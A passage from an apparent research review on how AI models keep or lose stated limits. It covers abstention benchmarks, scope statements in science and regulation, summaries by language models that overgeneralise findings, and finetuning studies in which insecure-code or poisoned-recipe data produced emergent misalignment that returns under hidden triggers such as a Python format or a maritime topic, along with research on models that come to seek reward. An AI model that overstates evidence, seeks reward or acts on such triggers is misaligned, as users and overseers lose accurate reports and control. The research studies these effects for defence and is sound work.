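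Language models can decline to answer by saying that they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and finetuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, though careful instructions helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states carried information about whether a problem was solvable, but the models often failed to decline the unsolvable ones.

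A question that nobody can answer is different from one that is too hard for a particular model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which describes training a model to reply "I don't know", notes that AbstentionBench has no separate category for questions that are answerable but beyond the model. The trained model declines these questions as well as the unanswerable ones. Declining them is sensible for a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

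### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input can be unfamiliar without the rule failing, and the rule can fail on an input that looks familiar. The cook's rule that water boils at 100°C gives an example of each combination:

| | The rule holds | The rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the cook | Tap water in the usual pan on the coast | De-gassed water in the usual pan |
| Unfamiliar to the cook | Tap water in a new red pan on the coast | Tap water on the mountain |

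A detector that compares pans by colour would flag the red pan and miss the de-gassed water. One that records air pressure would flag the mountain, even for a cook who used the vapour-pressure law, which holds there. An input's unfamiliarity depends on the training data and the features recorded, but whether the answer is wrong also depends on the rule and on the world. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

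*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found this gap in data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two standard tests detected a shift in every prediction task, but they did not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked well.

Li and colleagues add that flagging every change can be counterproductive. People want an image classifier to work on noisy photographs and on scans from another hospital, so a model that generalises well should treat these much like familiar images. If it does, its confidence and features will show little sign of the change.

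The ideal detector would flag an input exactly when the model's answer differed too much from the correct one. Hendrickx and colleagues note that nobody can build this detector directly, because the correct answers are unknown. A hospital can still find out whether a detector is useful by labelling some of its own flagged and unflagged cases. If the model is wrong on 30 of 100 flagged cases and 5 of 100 unflagged ones, sending the flagged cases to a doctor will prevent many errors. If the model is wrong on 6 of the flagged cases and 5 of the unflagged ones, the detector is flagging patients who are unusual in ways that hardly affect the model's accuracy.

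## Written limits on use in science, engineering and law

A hospital would have fewer unsuitable cases to detect if the people who built its model had stated which patients it was for. Psychologists, vehicle engineers and regulators have written rules for stating such limits in writing. A written limit, or explicit scope condition, helps only if the people who use the finding or model see it and act on it.

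### Narrow samples in psychology

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about "people" after testing mainly Western students. They cited a survey of leading journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Articles often described the participants only by age and gender.

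A narrow sample can mislead when people in different societies respond differently, as they sometimes do even in visual perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s, researchers tested people in 16 societies to measure how much longer one line had to be for the two to look equal. American undergraduates needed a difference of about a fifth, while San foragers in the Kalahari needed almost none.

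Henrich and colleagues accept that people probably share many basic traits. They would allow a tentative generalisation from one group to the species if good evidence showed that the trait varied little, much as chemists generalise from a few samples of bismuth. They would also allow it if the group lay near the middle of the human range, since the result would then be roughly right for most people, but American students are often at one end of that range.

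### Constraints on generality

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper in psychology should state which populations its findings cover and why the sample represents them. Methods sections already describe the sample, but readers who learn that the participants were students at the University of Illinois still can't tell whether the authors mean their conclusion to cover those students, all students or all adults.

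The proposed statement covers the materials, procedure and historical period as well as the participants. It should include known limits that are not obvious, and any factor that experts might reasonably expect to matter, even if untested. For example, a study of party loyalty carried out just before an election should mention the election. The statement ends by saying that the authors have no reason to think anything else matters. This avoids the qualification problem, because authors have to list only the exceptions they can anticipate, not every possible one.

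One example is a study of bridge players who expected to do better than they did, although they accurately remembered their past scores. According to its statement of limits, the same result should appear in other games where people regularly play against the same opponents, but it may hold only for games that combine skill and luck. The statement also lists what a repetition of the study would need, including players of mixed ability who meet at least weekly. Another researcher could test the possible limit by studying a game without luck.

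*Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* examined 728 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024 and found that authors had become markedly more restrained in their conclusions, but that the range of places and people they studied had changed little. Psychological Science (2026) now tells authors to discuss the limits on generalising their findings and to include the most important limits in the conclusions and the abstract. It lists overclaiming among the common reasons for rejecting a paper without review.

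Elsewhere, papers still do not always report where their participants came from. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68% came from Western countries, and for another 13% the papers did not state the country. In one journal, the share with no stated country was over 25%. Without this basic fact about the context, readers cannot work out the limits of the findings for themselves.

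### Automated vehicles

Engineers write limits for a system before anyone uses it. An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. The definition from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, includes restrictions on weather, location, time of day and type of road. Engineers choose this domain and then have to show that the system works throughout it, whereas chemists calculate a model's applicability domain from its training data.

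Suppose the domain is dry motorways in daylight at speeds up to 60 km/h. The car can check most of these conditions with a map, a clock, a rain sensor and a speedometer. If rain begins, a partly automated system can alert the driver to take over, while a more highly automated one must stop the car safely without help.

A limit that appears only in the manual is easier to ignore than one built into the product. In 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had used Autopilot on a kind of road that Tesla had not designed it for, and that the car had allowed this. The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

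### Context of use and intended purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA asks a company to define the model's *context of use*, meaning the model's role and scope in answering a particular question. The company then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. It plans and carries out tests suited to that risk, records the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

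In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the model alone decides, its influence is high and an error could do serious harm, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more or give the model a smaller role, for example by adding another test to the decision, so that less depends on the model even though its accuracy is unchanged. FDA guidance makes recommendations and does not bind companies.

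The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Among the systems it permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. These include systems for hiring or assessing credit, and safety components in some regulated products. Many of the rules refer to a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider (usually the company that develops it) intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents all help to define this purpose, so a company can't advertise a system for all patients and rely on a line in the manual that restricts it to adults.

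As far as the intended purpose requires, the provider's data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. For example, the provider of a hiring system for Portuguese employers may have to show that data from German applicants are suitable. The provider therefore has to examine and document the assumption that the training and deployment distributions are alike.

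Providers must also assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Without this rule, a provider could avoid responsibility by stating a very narrow purpose and leaving users to exceed it. If recruiters are likely to use a system designed to rank junior applicants for senior ones too, the provider must assess the risks of that use. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions.

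These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So there is no record yet of whether the rules change how companies write limits or how customers follow them.

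### Limits that authors state and then drop

Medical researchers often make claims that go beyond the people they studied, even in articles that state limits on generalising. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, examined 533 studies from four leading medical journals. About 63% of the articles mentioned limits on how far their results would generalise. Of these, 52% also made at least one claim that went beyond the people studied, such as a statement about what a treatment does for patients in general. The figure for articles that mentioned no such limits was about 56%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

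Some of the broad claims may be true, since a drug that works in Canada will often work in Italy. But only about 10% of the articles that generalised beyond the nationalities studied gave a reason to expect their findings to apply more widely, such as evidence that the populations were similar. Authors may also benefit from broad claims, since in the journal with the highest citation impact, articles with broader conclusions tended to receive more citations.

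Editorial rules may discourage generalised claims. The American Medical Association tells authors to limit their conclusions to the population their sample represents. In its journal, *JAMA*, 19% of articles made a generalised claim, compared with 84% in *The Lancet*. The journals differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rule caused the gap. It does show that a leading medical journal can publish mostly restricted conclusions.

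### Limits in summaries by language models

Many people read a summary instead of the original paper, and language models now write many of these summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Two experts coded each text as *generalised* if any statement of its results was broader in at least one of three ways. For a trial of a therapy, the differences might look like this:

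| Type of broader claim | Restricted version | Generalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, with no quantity | 75% of the patients improved | Patients improve with the therapy |
| Present tense | The therapy reduced symptoms | The therapy reduces symptoms |
| Guide to action | The therapy reduced symptoms | Doctors should offer the therapy |

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the experts. Readers may take generic statements to mean more than the evidence supports. In experiments with invented animals, people often accepted "lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of the lorches had them, but people who were given only that sentence inferred that over 90% of lorches had purple feathers.

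One of the original texts reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, but left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

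Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralisation in 26% to 73% of cases for the three worst models, depending on the model and the instructions. These figures are net differences. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised claim, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries when it was asked only for a summary. DeepSeek broadened 29 texts and narrowed 3, which gives the 26%. The 73% comes from Llama, which produced 93 summaries containing a generalised claim when it was told to avoid inaccuracies.

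Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a generalised claim were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies is lower. If 30% of the human summaries had contained such a claim, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, a little over twice as many. University press offices might have done worse than these specialists, who were writing for doctors.

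The coding compares each summary with its source. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" therefore counts as overgeneralisation even if the therapy works everywhere, while repeating an unjustified claim from the original does not. The results are good evidence that several models removed limits, but they do not show how many of the broader claims were false.

The models also differed greatly. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries contained a generalised claim, twice as many as among the abstracts. With a sample of that size, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the model preserved the limits. Overall, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised claim by about 90%.

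### Tests of newer models

Newer models have the same tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions and generic statements more highly than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generic statements for reporting science, but the human participants clearly disliked them.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search many documents and write a report with citations. They call a conclusion *smoothed* if the evidence supports part of it but not its full strength or breadth. They take the main conclusions from a report and search all the documents it cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then rates each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

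Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions (a score of 3 or more) on each of four question sets. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the ratings of 3 or more in a sample. They also can't show whether models have improved since the earlier study, which used a different measure and an easier task.

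The systems relied on short extracts from search results, which often left out the limits. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave these two models the full text of the documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

| | Web search only | Search and instructions | Full documents | Documents and instructions |
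|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the overstated conclusions in both models. The main message often stayed the same, but the models dropped words such as "definitively" and added the relevant conditions. So a model can keep a written limit in its summary if it is given the limit and told to keep it, though even then one in eight of Luna's conclusions was too strong.

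### When a written limit is useful

Limits that researchers state in advance are easier to test. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) points out that after a failed replication, people can treat any difference in procedure as important or trivial. A post on a statistics blog, *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, complains that authors bring up conditions only after someone fails to reproduce their result. Lange's runner did the same when he blamed the third Sunday in March. If the bridge study had listed its conditions beforehand, its researchers could not easily blame a failed replication on the colour of the cards.

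A written limit also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If a provider states that its model is for adults, a hospital that uses it on children has ignored the instructions, while the provider has to explain any failure on adults. But this gives providers a reason to write limits that are narrower than necessary, and a hospital may then go without a model that would have worked for its patients. The FDA's approach helps here because it ties the limit to evidence, so a company that wants a wider use can run more tests.

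Readers learn little from a vague limit. "These results may not apply to other populations" is true of almost any study and doesn't identify a population to check. "These results may not apply to games without luck" is more informative because it could turn out to be wrong.

The more serious objection to written limits is that people neglect them. The medical articles, the Tesla crash and the summaries all involved written limits, but each limit was separate from what people used. It was in another part of the medical article, in Tesla's manual, or in the source but not the summary. Woodward argues convincingly that a rule can explain something without containing its own limits, but readers often receive only the rule. For them, it is safer to put the most important condition in the same sentence as the conclusion, or to have the system check it.

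Neither remedy covers conditions that nobody foresaw. A hospital that stated in 2019 that its model was for adult inpatients would not have excluded patients with COVID-19, because doctors did not yet know of the disease. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how well the systems perform after sale. Such data can reveal a condition missing from the written limits, but only after the model has been used on some of the cases that the condition would have excluded.

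## Language models trained with the context stated

Developers can state a limit in a model's training examples as well as in the instructions for its users. If a behaviour belongs only in a certain context, each example of it can begin with a sentence describing that context. The sentence is an explicit scope condition. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models limit the behaviour to the stated context, mostly using behaviours that would be unwanted elsewhere.

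### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned language models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The finetuned models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. In this research, a *misaligned* answer is roughly one that is harmful, deceptive or hostile to people, and another language model usually judges the answers. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not change in this way, so finetuning on code was not enough to cause it.

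All the training examples involved code, so they fit both "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about code and good ones elsewhere" equally well. Which rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, as it did for the photographs with red pixels. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) mentions, as a possible explanation, a suggestion by Edward Turner and colleagues that a general change is a more stable solution than a narrow one. This may be because a narrow change has to include a boundary as well as the behaviour, and examples that all come from inside the boundary don't teach where it is.

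Finetuning on harmless examples can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues finetuned a model on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model began to give some misaligned answers. Finetuning on answers that expressed popular tastes did not have this effect.

### Describing the behaviour in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* is an attempt to supply the missing boundary. Tan and colleagues published it in October 2025, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. It has three steps:

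1. Write a short prompt that describes or requests the unwanted behaviour.
2. Add it to the training examples that show the behaviour, and finetune as usual.
3. Leave the prompt out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on two harmless habits, answering in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They finetuned a model on short mathematics questions whose answers showed both habits, and the model then showed both even in general conversation. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered general questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the prompt described the capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. For unclear reasons, the Spanish prompt also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, but not in a smaller model from another developer.

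The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded every training example of insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a model finetuned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so relying on ambience would lead to mistakes. Training with an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading examples. People had to know about the misleading pattern before they could write the instruction, so the method does not help with conditions that nobody has noticed.

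### Why the wording matters

Tan and colleagues tested whether the prompts worked merely by making training look different from use. If so, any prompt would work, because the model could tie what it learned to the prompt's presence. One prompt told the model that it writes code for users and that the code often has a subtle error. A placebo prompt kept most of the wording but left out the mention of errors. The first prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but the placebo did not. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that an instruction about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse than one that described the misleading clue.

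Tan and colleagues propose that a suitable prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model in general. A language model learns by reducing its *loss* on each answer, which is −ln *p* if the model gives that answer a probability of *p*. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, and would use capitals 1% of the time whatever the language. Its loss on these two features of a Spanish answer in capitals is

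$$-\ln 0.01-\ln 0.01\approx 4.6+4.6=9.2 .$$

If the prompt raises the probability of Spanish to 95%, the loss becomes

$$-\ln 0.95-\ln 0.01\approx 0.05+4.6=4.65 .$$

Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the capitals, so that is mostly what the model learns.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. They first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than one that mentioned capitals. A prompt can therefore work through an association the model has only recently learned.

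Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brought out a behaviour before finetuning, the better it usually was at suppressing that behaviour afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, no prompt brought out the behaviour, yet several still reduced it, so the strength of the behaviour before training is an imperfect guide to how well a prompt will work. Those prompts may have made the training answers more probable without making them common. Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against flattery in a mathematics task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

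### Where the behaviour comes back

A model that behaves well when the prompt is absent may still misbehave under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cases after several treatments meant to prevent emergent misalignment. They call it *conditional misalignment* when a model gives misaligned answers only to prompts that share features with the training data.

One treatment is to mix harmful training examples with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When the question was about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared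 with 0% for a road trip.

The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The test questions were unrelated to code, but in one version a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) told the model to write its answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
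|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Someone who used only the standard format would have found little wrong with a model whose training examples were 90% insecure code.

Nobody stated a context in these two experiments, but the mixture of harmful and harmless examples implied one. The models learned a boundary from this mixture, but not one that a person would have drawn. A person who saw the recipes would probably conclude that the poison belonged only in fish recipes. The model's harmful behaviour spread from recipes to business advice and leisure, but mostly when the topic was related to the sea.

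Models trained with the context stated can still give misaligned answers. In another of Betley's datasets, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on it had seemed well behaved. Dubiński and colleagues then placed the test questions inside a similar request for class materials, which added that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

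After inoculation with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers even when prompted with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt could also bring a behaviour back. One dataset contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Models finetuned without an inoculation prompt gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used this format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always prevented this when the prompt was absent in use. With the prompt, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, and they often did so with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training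 runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

Some changes to training reduced the leaks. When Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the Python format led to misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that described this behaviour. When another model had written the wrong answers, the same prompt later led to misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and a prompt asking for right answers no longer had any effect. This did not work for every model.

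### A marker with a taught meaning

Ordinary words have many associations, which may be why so many prompts can bring a behaviour back. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore invented a marker that was new to their large model. Before finetuning, they trained the model on documents totalling about 300 million words and word fragments. These described AI systems that behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode, indicated by the marker, and normally outside it. Many also explained that the bad behaviour was due to the mode, so the training repeated both the limit on the behaviour and the reason for it. The researchers then finetuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the marker in the system prompt.

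Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompt but without the documents. On tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless features of the training answers, such as German or a Shakespearean style, still carried over to other subjects. But ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and about as good on the other tests.

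The invented marker did not prevent leaks, which occurred when O'Brien and colleagues told the model that it was "in quarantine mode", "in sandbox mode" or "in simulation mode" without using the marker.

| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the model was finetuned on risky advice, all four prompts led to almost no misbehaviour, so their wording alone does not explain the misbehaviour seen after finetuning. In a related experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for risky advice instead of giving them examples to imitate. These models often still showed the behaviour when the prompt containing the marker was negated, though this varied between runs.

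Stating the condition more often did not reliably make it more effective. In a separate comparison, the rate of risky advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of the documents but rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. Each document describes bad behaviour and restricts it to the quarantine mode, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that more documents may make the behaviour more prominent than the restriction. The method also did not work consistently on a smaller model from the same family.

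Part of the benefit remained when the statement had nothing to do with unsafe behaviour. Some models learned from documents in which the marker meant only that the AI would steer every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it would behave as usual. These documents reduced misbehaviour by about 9 percentage points for risky advice and 13 on the other tests, a smaller reduction than the documents about unsafe behaviour produced. So part of the effect probably arises because models tie what they learn to any distinctive feature of the training prompts, an explanation that Tan's placebo seemed to exclude.

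### Adapters instead of words

If a behaviour becomes tied to words, one remedy is to supply the context in a form that no later prompt can reproduce. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this with *adapters*, small sets of extra numbers that change how a model behaves and can be attached or removed. They first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour. With that adapter attached and fixed, they train a second on examples that show both wanted and unwanted behaviour. The first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

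Riché and colleagues tested the basic version of their method in three experiments where inoculation prompting had left unexpected triggers, and found no triggers that their method had added. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or referred to the subject of the training data. A program that searched more freely for harmful answers also found no new triggers, which they call weak evidence that none exist.

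Adapters can also suppress behaviours that no prompt brings out. In one test, the training answers were in French and written in a cipher that the model could not use on request. With the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in that training was enciphered. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

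The basic method also suppresses more of the wanted behaviour. Versions that kept more of the wanted behaviour suppressed the unwanted behaviour less and let some of the triggers return. On average over nine experiments, the adapters offered a better trade-off than the alternatives, but the results are too uncertain to establish how much better.

### Why varied training favours general traits

Training a model on many kinds of task, which a developer might do to prevent unwanted generalisation, may instead encourage it for some behaviours. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during such training. The framework predicts that, with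 the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

To see why, suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can gain from all 1,000. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each local trick can gain from only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still gain from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a simplified model, in which a reward-seeking strategy could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough.

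A trait can also spread without being useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated learner, in which a trait that merely accompanied good answers became more common although the reward did not depend on it. For example, suppose half of a model's answers cite a source, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often it is correct, the share that cite a source rises to

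$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.4}=60\%.$$

A trait that never appears in the model's answers cannot spread in this way, however well it would go with reward.

Good traits can also generalise beyond the context they were trained in. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on conversations about health alone also reduced cheating and deception in other areas, as the developers wanted.

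The evidence that real models come to seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in reinforcement learning sided more with what they had been taught their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model. That course project studied a different model with different training, so it does not refute the prediction that models come to seek reward, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run has this effect.

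### What the model treats as similar

Something other than the stated condition or its plain meaning may determine where a behaviour comes back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. They finetuned two models on harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original prompt. Many other prompts gave rates in between.

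For each prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal numbers just before it began to answer, and measured how closely they matched the average for the inoculated training examples. They used a separate program to measure how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. They compared each measure with how often the prompt brought the behaviour back, and did the same for models trained to write in capitals. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure ranks the prompts in the same order as how often they brought the behaviour back.

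| Behaviour | Model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Smaller | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Larger | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Smaller | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Larger | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt that looks different to a reader can therefore put the model in nearly the same state as the training prompt. This result is a correlation, found in one family of models for two behaviours, and it does not establish that the internal state causes the behaviour to return. But it fits the other experiments, since a sentence and its negation share their subject and most of their words, and a fishing trip has something in common with a fish recipe. The learned boundary most plausibly depends on how similar the prompts are in the model's internal state, rather than on the condition that people stated. Stating the condition still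 has an effect, as the placebo tests show, but the model does not apply it as a rule with a definite limit. People can make a similar mistake, as the bushfire commanders did when they tied contradictory rules to the description of a fire's purpose.

Developers could use internal similarity to choose which prompts to test, but they would need access to the model's internal numbers and to know which behaviour to look for.

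Most of these experiments used short finetuning on a few thousand uniform examples, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their own set-up as small-scale and artificial. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves strong biases in a model's internal numbers, which simple tools can use to identify the subject of the training data. A model trained on broader data might have weaker traces and different triggers. Developers' own training also differs in ways that seem to help. Models often learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning, and both practices reduced the leaks in some of Dubiński and colleagues' tests. Riché and colleagues cite a study of Anthropic's training in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. But harmful examples in ordinary training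 data nearly always come mixed with harmless ones, and under that condition the standard tests missed the effects of the fish recipes and the insecure code.
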